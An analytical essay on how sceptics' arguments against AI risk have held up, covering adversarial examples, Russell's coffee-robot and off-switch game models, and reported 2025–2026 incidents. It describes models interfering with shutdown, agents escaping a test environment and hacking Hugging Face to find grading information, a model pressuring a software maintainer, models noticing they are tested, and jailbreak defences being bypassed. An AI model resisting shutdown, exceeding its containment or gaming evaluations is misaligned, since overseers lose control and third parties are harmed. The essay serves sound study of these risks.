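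A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum of pixels, but the attack still works because engineers choose designs that behave almost like weighted sums, which are easier to train. The attacker uses backpropagation to find which direction of change in each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. In the best-known demonstration, this changed a network's classification of an image from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

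Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how well training could make a network resist these attacks. They altered images of handwritten digits more heavily, though people could still read them easily, and one type of network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained a larger version on attacked images, generating new ones throughout training, its error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead barely helped. The improved network was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its mistakes. An image that fooled one network often fooled another with a different design, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

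"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) compared machine learning classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that worked well on ordinary data but failed on inputs altered slightly to fool it. The paper did not conclude that deep learning was hopeless, because simpler models had the same weakness and a deep network could in principle represent a function that resisted the attack, if someone found a way to train it.

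### Failures outside the training data

Adversarial examples need an attacker, but networks also failed in situations that were only slightly unfamiliar. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, collected the evidence in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He listed ten limits of deep learning and traced many of them to a single cause, that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs further away.

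One case was *Breakout*, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A widely shared video of DeepMind's program described it as realising, after four hours of training, that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious later tested a more efficient successor, which failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A person who understood walls and paddles would have adapted almost at once, so the program seems to have learned only what to do in particular arrangements of the screen.

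Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a short passage, such as which quarterback won a certain Super Bowl. They added one irrelevant sentence to the passage, in this example about a made-up quarterback in a made-up game. Average accuracy across sixteen programs fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus's simplest example was his own experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary, and then gave them odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110), because the last digit had been 0 in every training example and the network had never learned to produce a 1 there. Adding units and layers did not help. People, by contrast, can learn to repeat what they are given from a few examples and apply the rule to anything.

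The article mainly argues about how to do AI research. Marcus mentioned apocalyptic fears only in passing, saying they seemed "for now" to be the stuff of science fiction. He was more worried that the field would get stuck refining one accessible kind of model.

### A limited system and a limited method

Nobody disputes that the systems of 2015 were narrow and brittle. Dismissing the risk on those grounds requires the stronger claim that deep learning could not lead to general ability, or not for a very long time. The sceptics were more careful about that claim than people who quote them tend to be. Brooks wrote that nobody knew how hard the missing parts would be. He also recalled that many researchers had been sure there was no future in backpropagation, and that "they were wrong". Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with older methods that manipulate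 symbols by explicit rules. He granted that, with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for anything else.

Some researchers who did not dismiss the danger also had doubts about the method. Hinton said in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and suggested that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods.

The field then developed partly as LeCun had asked. In June 2017, nine months after he listed attention among the obstacles, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design built almost entirely around a mechanism also called attention. OpenAI and others trained transformers to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, a way of filling in blanks that needs no labels. LeCun had said in a talk announced in Robohub's *The Next Frontier in AI (Unsupervised)* (2016) that machines should learn from raw data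 "such as video or text". His slides the next January were mostly about video, but text turned out to be the quicker route.

Ng had said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. The transformer was a new design, and its training task was different from labelling photographs, but it is still a many-layered network trained by backpropagation. Much of the improvement came from making these networks bigger, which Ng had anticipated. He told Harris in 2015 that progress came largely from more computing power and more data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and fuel, and he called this an unpopular opinion in academia. Brooks had said that adding more computation would not be enough.

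### Where each limit stands in 2026

Deep learning no longer depends much on labelled data, since language models get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text. People still rate answers and write examples in the later stages of training.

People still learn from far less text than models do, as Ng had pointed out. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, so the model was trained on over a hundred thousand times as much language. But models can now pick up more after training. Marcus invented the word "schmister", for a sister between 10 and 21, to show that people can learn a concept from one definition, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for this. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them correctly in new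 sentences.

Deep learning systems' common sense, as tested in text, has improved more than the sceptics expected. By 2019 several systems scored above 90% on Winograd schemas. Marcus had also listed questions that he thought nobody had even tried to tackle with deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Any current chatbot can answer that one, and can handle Jordan's "not near a river". Chatbots also have little trouble now with long sentences that nest one clause inside another, which Marcus had described as a limit of deep learning. But high scores on the schemas did not settle whether the systems had common sense as LeCun meant it, because a program can score well by learning regularities in the test sentences that their designers missed.

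The charge that deep learning is narrow rested most directly on its poor transfer from one task to another. DeepMind's Atari program needed fresh training for each game, whereas a single model now writes software, translates and drafts contracts. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a hard test of this breadth. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent first scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and two other leading models about 21%. The top score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best model still fell short of the human professional on more than half of the projects.

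LeCun said there was no good recipe for training systems to do even "a little bit of reasoning", but there is one now, at least for mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page proof, found by an internal Claude model, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

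These results also bear on Marcus's explanation of brittleness. Language models' success with everyday questions probably comes in good part from training data so large that little lies outside it, rather than from an ability to go beyond that data. But the size of the data can't fully explain how they solved a problem that nobody had solved before, because the answer was not in the data.

Marcus's complaints about prior knowledge and a changing world have become less serious because developers can give a model a textbook, a set of rules or this morning's news along with the question, and let it search for more. His complaint about causation is harder to judge. Models can explain why growing taller does not teach children words, which was Marcus's example, but working out causes from raw data is difficult for both models and people.

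Researchers can identify some of the concepts that a network represents internally, but they still cannot generally trace why it gave a particular answer. Determined attackers can also still fool networks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

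Jordan wanted guarantees like those civil engineers can give for a bridge, and expected them to take decades. So far he looks right about AI in general. Mathematics is the exception, because a separate program can check a formal proof line by line, so the reliability of the network that wrote it doesn't matter. Progress may be so uneven because only some work can be checked automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. On a checkable task, a system can practise against an automatic marker and discard its failures, but much professional work has no such marker.

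Brooks's essay has held up best on the physical world, where robots are still far behind chatbots. Robohub noted in November 2026 that a report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, lists AI that acts through a body among the field's open grand challenges. But researchers have since done what Brooks said nobody was really trying to do. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a model trained on web text and images to control a robot arm.

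### Whether a brittle system is a safe one

The inference from "brittle" to "safe" is partly reasonable. A machine trying to take control from people would have to handle many unfamiliar situations while opponents looked for its weak points. A game-playing program that fails when someone moves the paddle could not do that, so brittleness was a good reason not to fear the systems of 2015.

The argument from brittleness gets weaker as systems improve, because a system can be both superhuman and brittle. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find its weaknesses, and an improved version of this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at full strength. It won with a strange encircling tactic that an amateur could learn and use. Later attempts to repair the flaw made attacks harder, but new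 attackers still succeeded.

A sceptic can take some comfort from KataGo's defeats, since people may always be able to find a trick that works. However, the researchers had a copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked, and it did not learn from losing. Strong human players had faced such programs for years without finding the tactic. People confronting a dangerous system might not be able to practise against it millions of times first.

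Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has a similar gap when used as a reason for calm. He was right that a chess program does not know it is outsmarting anyone, but one still beat Kasparov. Whether a machine can cause harm depends on what it can do, and understanding matters only as far as the machine needs it to succeed. Brooks believed it would need a great deal. This is a claim about how hard a task is, and it would have to be argued for each task.

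Brittleness is a poor reason for reassurance, because brittle systems are also dangerous when people rely on them. In the interview that made him known as a sceptic, Jordan warned that people who build on data without proper error estimates will sometimes make "disastrously bad decisions" and won't be able to tell in advance which ones. A 2021 opinion piece, NBC's *The killer robots are coming*, applied the point to weapons that choose targets by computer vision, which an enemy would have every reason to fool. Someone can accept all this and still dismiss the risk from superintelligence, because these are accidents with limited systems.

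This brittleness bears more directly on Bostrom's argument because developers also use learning to make systems behave well. LeCun's slides proposed giving a machine an objective with two parts, a fixed safeguard and a part trained to estimate what its human trainers value. The trained part would be another network, so it too would misjudge some inputs. A machine that looks for the plan this network scores highest is much like the attacker who nudges pixels. Both search for inputs that change the score, and some of those will be inputs where the score is wrong. A more capable machine searches more thoroughly and finds more of them. Training against known attacks helps, as it did with the handwritten digits, but that network still got 17.9% of the attacked images wrong, usually with confidence.

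## The argument that machines have no drives

Oren Etzioni and Yann LeCun saw no reason why a machine would want to survive or to rule anyone, even if it became extremely capable. This argument concerns motive, so unlike the argument from brittleness, it does not automatically weaken as technology improves.

### Intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in December 2014. He wrote that the dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He thought people confused the two because they feared becoming irrelevant, according to excerpts in the University of Washington computer science department's post *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

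Etzioni (2017) set out the distinction between intelligence and autonomy more fully in an October lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, using a two-by-two table. He gave teenagers drinking on a Saturday night as an example of high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was the reverse, since it chose its moves but could not choose to play a different game. A computer virus has no intelligence, but it does damage because it copies itself between machines without permission. Etzioni thought that weapons, too, are frightening when they decide for themselves whom to kill, and that more intelligence might even help them spare civilians.

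The distinction is sound and resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from goals. But it is reassuring only if people keep machines' autonomy low. In 2014 they had little choice, because no program could do much useful work unsupervised. Developers have since added autonomy because customers wanted it, and companies now sell AI agents for their ability to carry out long tasks without asking at every step.

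Etzioni's lecture also included an example of a machine causing harm without any drive. He imagined telling an assistant on his laptop to free up disk space. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and every copy of a funding proposal, then reports success. Etzioni blamed a lack of common sense, because recognizing harm requires a great deal of understanding. He wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. LeCun and Stuart Russell later argued about whether a capable machine would interfere with such a switch.

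### Instincts that evolution did not supply

LeCun made his version of the argument in a September 2015 email interview with Business Insider, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He expected many machines to have emotions, which he regarded as effects of basic drives and of anticipating rewards. But he saw "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts", and he thought designers could build in altruism instead. He believed machines would be greedy or murderous only if people built them that way, and he couldn't see why anyone would.

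Early in 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that the worry was about side effects, not malevolence. He quoted Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about those.

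LeCun had also suggested, not quite seriously, that people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy a dangerous general one. He repeated the idea in a Quora question session reported in City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, saying that people "would have to be very stupid" to let AI threaten their existence.

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* (2017), an interviewer asked LeCun about side effects, giving the example of a hedge fund's program that is told to maximise returns and finds that the best plan is to buy a lot of food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that most companies simply maximise profits, and that laws keep them from wrecking the economy. He expected rules to restrain AI too, and thought that making it reliable would take time, as it had with aeroplanes. This is a reasonable answer about how people would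 control a harmful goal, but it doesn't show that the goal would not arise.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument most fully in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an essay published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns or claws, which help an animal to survive but don't create the drive to dominate. They argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They pointed out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and that the females don't seek dominance. If people had evolved from orangutans, they might not assume that intelligence and dominance go together.

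Zador and LeCun's essay is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone produces ambition. But Bostrom expects a machine to protect itself because it could not otherwise finish its task, and that reason does not depend on the machine having evolved.

### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and an argument broke out in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves most of it. A commenter named Elliot Olds began by telling LeCun that he had never addressed instrumental convergence. As an example, Olds said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down.

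Russell followed with a toy example in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell said that nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

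Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, *p* is the chance that someone switches it off before it delivers, and *c* is the value, in the same units, that the robot gives up to prevent the shutdown.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 1 − *p*.
- If it prevents the shutdown, it expects 1 − *c*.

It therefore prevents the shutdown whenever *p* is greater than *c*. If the chance of a shutdown is 5% and the penalty for interfering is 0.01, its expected value is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it interferes, so it interferes. If the penalty were 0.10, the expected value of interfering would be only 0.90, and it would leave the switch alone. In Russell's version there is no penalty, so it interferes if there is any chance of a shutdown.

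### LeCun's reply

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun for his response to this argument. LeCun said he understood it but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He mainly proposed adding safeguard terms to the objective, with a way to add more if the machine behaved badly in an unforeseen way.

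In the coffee example, a safeguard could take the form of a penalty *s* for interfering with the switch. With this penalty, the robot expects 1 − *c* − *s* from interfering, so it interferes only if *p* is greater than *c* + *s*. Since *p* can't be more than 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough. LeCun was right that a simple term stops the robot from interfering in Russell's example, and Russell went too far in saying that nobody could address the problem.

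However, the penalty has to exceed the expected loss from a shutdown. Suppose the robot's job is to keep an office in coffee for a year, which is worth 1,000 cups. A 5% chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of 50 cups, so a one-cup penalty no longer deters the robot from interfering with the switch. The designers could forbid interference altogether, but then they would have to define it. Suppose they forbid the robot to touch the switch, but it can lock the kitchen door instead, which reduces its reward by 0.02 cups. In the one-cup case, it expects 0.98 cups if it locks the door and 0.95 if it leaves it open, so it locks the door. A ban on anything that makes a shutdown less likely would rule out locking the door, but it would also rule out making good coffee, because people rarely switch off a robot they are pleased with.

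Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, raised the same difficulty in the thread. He thought there were too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies had strong reasons to start selling AI before it was safe enough.

LeCun also replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That is true of a task with a clear end, but not of Olds's stock-market program. He argued that a superintelligent machine would still be physically vulnerable, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. In comments included in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, he added that a smarter machine would need more space and power, and so would be easier to attack. He also argued that a second machine built only to disable the first would win if it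 had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

### How the exchange went on

Zador raised a different objection to Russell's example. He argued that attacking people is risky for any robot that isn't all-powerful, because people who are attacked may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot, he said, would have countless other ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

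Russell replied that he had only described the best plan in the example as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. I think Russell had the stronger argument. Zador showed that a robot might well not kill anyone, but the force field in Zador's example would still stop people from correcting it.

LeCun then returned to his car analogy, saying that a car without brakes would kill people, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also wondered why anyone would build a machine that did not share human values, though she accepted that getting the values right was still a research problem. Russell answered that people were doing it "all the time". He said designers normally gave a system a fixed objective and assumed it was the right one, as with social media software that maximised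 clicks.

Trying to sum up, Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and what they want. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not, because failure could be existential. Bengio also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous AI whatever safeguards other people had developed.

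LeCun considered the problem an old one. He argued that societies had used laws to correct the objectives of people and companies for thousands of years, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. As evidence, he said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had changed it only after it did damage. The example supports both of them, since Facebook did correct its mistake, as LeCun said it would, but clever people had still made it.

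Russell responded to LeCun's claim that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such" by asking whether anyone had designed climate change. He described fossil-fuel companies as machines with a fixed objective, profit, that had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to restrain them.

When Bengio suggested that a future AI might defeat attempts to give it a safe objective, LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI to set the objective. Bengio replied that, in his experience, networks that evaluate other networks tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed evaluator goes wrong.

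By the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee everything an objective will lead to, so people must be able to change it and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could not change. In his last comment, Bengio said that more capable systems find loopholes more easily and do more damage with them, so people may get less warning.

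### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objective, rather than have designers keep adding safeguards to a fixed one. He had worked on this idea with colleagues at Berkeley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites LeCun's 2015 interview for the view that a machine will not resist a shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself, and examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

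In their model, the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose it is deciding whether to make coffee. There is a 70% chance that the person would like some, worth +4, and a 30% chance that coffee would be a bad idea, perhaps for medical reasons, worth −6. The person knows which is true.

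| What the robot does | Coffee is welcome (70%) | Coffee is a bad idea (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee without asking | +4 | −6 | +1.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | +4 | 0 | +2.8 |

Letting the person decide is best because the person stops the robot only when coffee would do harm. This robot learns from a shutdown that the coffee would have done harm, whereas the first coffee robot only lost the chance to deliver a cup. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch alone, and it does strictly better if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

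The result depends on the person choosing well, and a confident robot has reason to overrule a person who makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, the average from letting them decide falls to 2.8 − 4.6*e*, which is still better than acting without asking as long as *e* is below about 39%. But if the robot is 99% sure that coffee is welcome, it expects 3.9 from acting at once, and it defers only if the person chooses wrongly less than about 1.5% of the time.

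A robot sometimes should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is too uncertain about what people want gets less done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) described the fine balance designers would have to strike between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

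The model also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, which is unlikely with a superintelligence. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example a person wants to delete some files, and only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows which version its deletion code was written for, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely:

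| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking, because that code can at worst fail harmlessly, and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less.

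The off-switch game therefore gives Russell a partial answer. It shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but that reason weakens if the machine becomes confident or knows things that people don't. Both are likely in a machine much more capable than its users.

### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

The exchange left open two questions that could not be answered with mathematics: whether harmful subgoals appear in real systems when nobody designs them in, and whether designers would notice and correct them in time.

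In 2019 LeCun had a good reason to doubt that AI systems adopt subgoals of their own. He pointed out that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system on an objective in advance, and it then carried out its task without inventing new ways to pursue the objective in the real world. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the debate was about "the sex of angels". Agents built on language models now invent their own ways to complete tasks, so researchers can observe what subgoals they adopt.

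In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test but told the models that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the interference stopped. This suggests the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later tested a wider range of models and instructions, and some models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to.

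The best-known real incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment cut off from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of agents took part, and they were looking for information on how the test was graded.

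In a separate incident that month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model attacked a real software project and pressured the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

### Careless engineering or unauthorised goals

LeCun blamed the incidents on bad engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quoted him on 1 October as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

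Michael Jordan agreed in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* three days later. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, recorded his view that OpenAI had run rather stupid experiments in which it let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. Jordan said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni similarly said that the law should hold people responsible for what their AI systems do and that "My AI did it" was no excuse.

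People with no stake in the old dispute have made similar arguments. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, denied that the agent had gone rogue, since it "was asked to do something, and it did it", even though it cheated. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, pointed out that developers train agents to persist with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI gave these agents a lot of freedom in how they carried out their tasks. He thought talk of agents going rogue obscured the company's responsibility. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned that such talk could even thwart the official investigations.

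Others put more weight on what the agents were trying to do. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which quoted Woodward's remark, itself described an agent pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Kapoor and Narayanan, who looked for a middle ground, wrote that most people in AI safety saw a crisis in giving AI the right goals and expected it to get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Researchers also told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents.

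These accounts are closer than they sound. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked, they behaved like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. OpenAI asked them to solve a test, and breaking into another company became a step towards solving it, although nobody had designed that in and no survival instinct was involved. LeCun's description therefore comes close to conceding that harmful subgoals can appear by themselves. He can fairly reply that these agents were looking for answers to a test, not trying to survive or dominate anyone, and that the hacking incident is poor evidence that they would.

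LeCun's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his position in 2019, when he argued that the danger belonged to a fantasy world because nobody clever enough to build such machines would leave out the safeguards. He now says that one of the leading companies built its safeguards horribly. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Its agents had begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and they caused an outage in early July. However, OpenAI did detect the intrusion, investigate it and announce changes, which is the process of correction that LeCun had described. The process worked, though only after limited damage had been done.

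### How to tell the two readings apart

A security flaw in the container explains how an agent got out but not why it tried, so the useful measure is the number of escape attempts, including failed ones. Researchers could put agents in a well-secured environment, tell them plainly what is forbidden, and give them an acceptable way to report that they can't do the task. The last condition matters because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its account of what went wrong.

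If attempts then almost disappear, and stay rare on unfamiliar tasks and in more capable models, LeCun and Jordan are right that ordinary good engineering is enough. If agents keep trying even though they understand the rule, better containers will hide the problem only until an agent finds a way through them.

The UK institute came closest to this test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), a follow-up to its own incident, though it varied only what it told the model about the target. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Etzioni's explanation of the deleted dataset doesn't fit this case, because the model could identify the harm and attacked anyway.

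Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, as LeCun would predict if developers learn from their mistakes. But their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. Models that behave well because they classify the scenario as a test would show the same decline, so fewer attacks are good evidence only if the models can't detect that they are being watched.

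## The argument that the warnings came from outsiders

Hawking was a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher, and Musk and Gates businessmen. A common reply to all four was that they did not build AI, and that the people who did were not worried. Rodney Brooks opened his November 2014 Robohub essay by complaining about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". This argument is about whom to believe, which mattered because most readers could not judge the technical dispute themselves.

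### The "genuine" researchers

Journalists distinguished outsiders from AI researchers more sharply than the researchers did. In Splinter's text of the interview where Andrew Ng made his comparison with Mars, the interviewer described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", while Ng spoke only for "those of us shipping AI technology". The article also named an exception, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

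Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) within days of Gates's remarks. The magazine had chosen researchers for their work on machine learning rather than their opinions, and it reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise. Its March issue carried *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, which said that few people who actually worked in AI were "particularly worried". Both articles quoted Yoshua Bengio.

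That may have been a fair account of the mood in the field, but the warnings did not all come from outsiders. Stuart Russell, an AI professor, co-wrote Hawking's article of May 2014, the first of the prominent warnings.

### Two lists in May 2015

In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, Ramez Naam, who had worked at Microsoft, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted four people who were: Oren Etzioni, Yann LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University. Littman took some near-term dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy, but thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and turn on people. LeCun himself said that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were not "A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists".

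Naam disclosed that he was not an AI researcher either, though he had managed some. Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* that The Libertarian Republic also ran Naam's article.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the same month with a counter-list, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that articles of this kind always quoted the same few people and never mentioned that others disagreed. To get onto his list, a researcher had to be a much-cited full professor at a good university or a highly respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a singularity in the near future. Besides Russell, the list included:

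- David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, who thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves and called this "incredibly dangerous", though he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected AI to pass the human level in the mid-2020s and the risks to become practically important after that.
- Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher in Lugano, who said Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".
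- Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, who said future AIs "will not be under our control".

Alexander also listed Alan Turing, who had expected machines to take control at some stage, and Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good. The worry was therefore about as old as the field, and some of its founders had held it.

The list overstates how many researchers were worried, because its criteria admitted anyone who expected a singularity soon, whether or not they feared it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. But the list refuted the claim that nobody who built AI took the subject seriously. Krakovna (2015) shared it with the Future of Life Institute's readers in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

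Alexander worried that his list would make the field look more divided than it was. He wrote that the sceptics kept repeating that AI was nowhere near human level and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He thought both camps wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and nobody to panic. He quoted LeCun as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, had told an interviewer that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified early effort. Alexander thought the two camps mainly disagreed about whether preparation could wait, and that the answer depended on whether AI might pass the human level too fast for anyone to react.

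This describes LeCun's and Horvitz's views in those quotations well, but not those of Brooks, who called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". Some people who were worried about AI have also changed their positions since. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

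An economist writing for Econlib found the competing lists of experts less reassuring. He wrote that economists can also produce long lists of experts on both sides of the minimum wage debate, because nobody knows enough to say who is right. If the same is true of AI and extinction, the disagreement is itself a reason to worry.

### What building a system teaches

In 2015, Ng was a better source than Hawking on whether an image classifier might be a danger to its owners. People who build a system know what it can do and how it fails, but predicting what its successors will do, and when, is a different skill.

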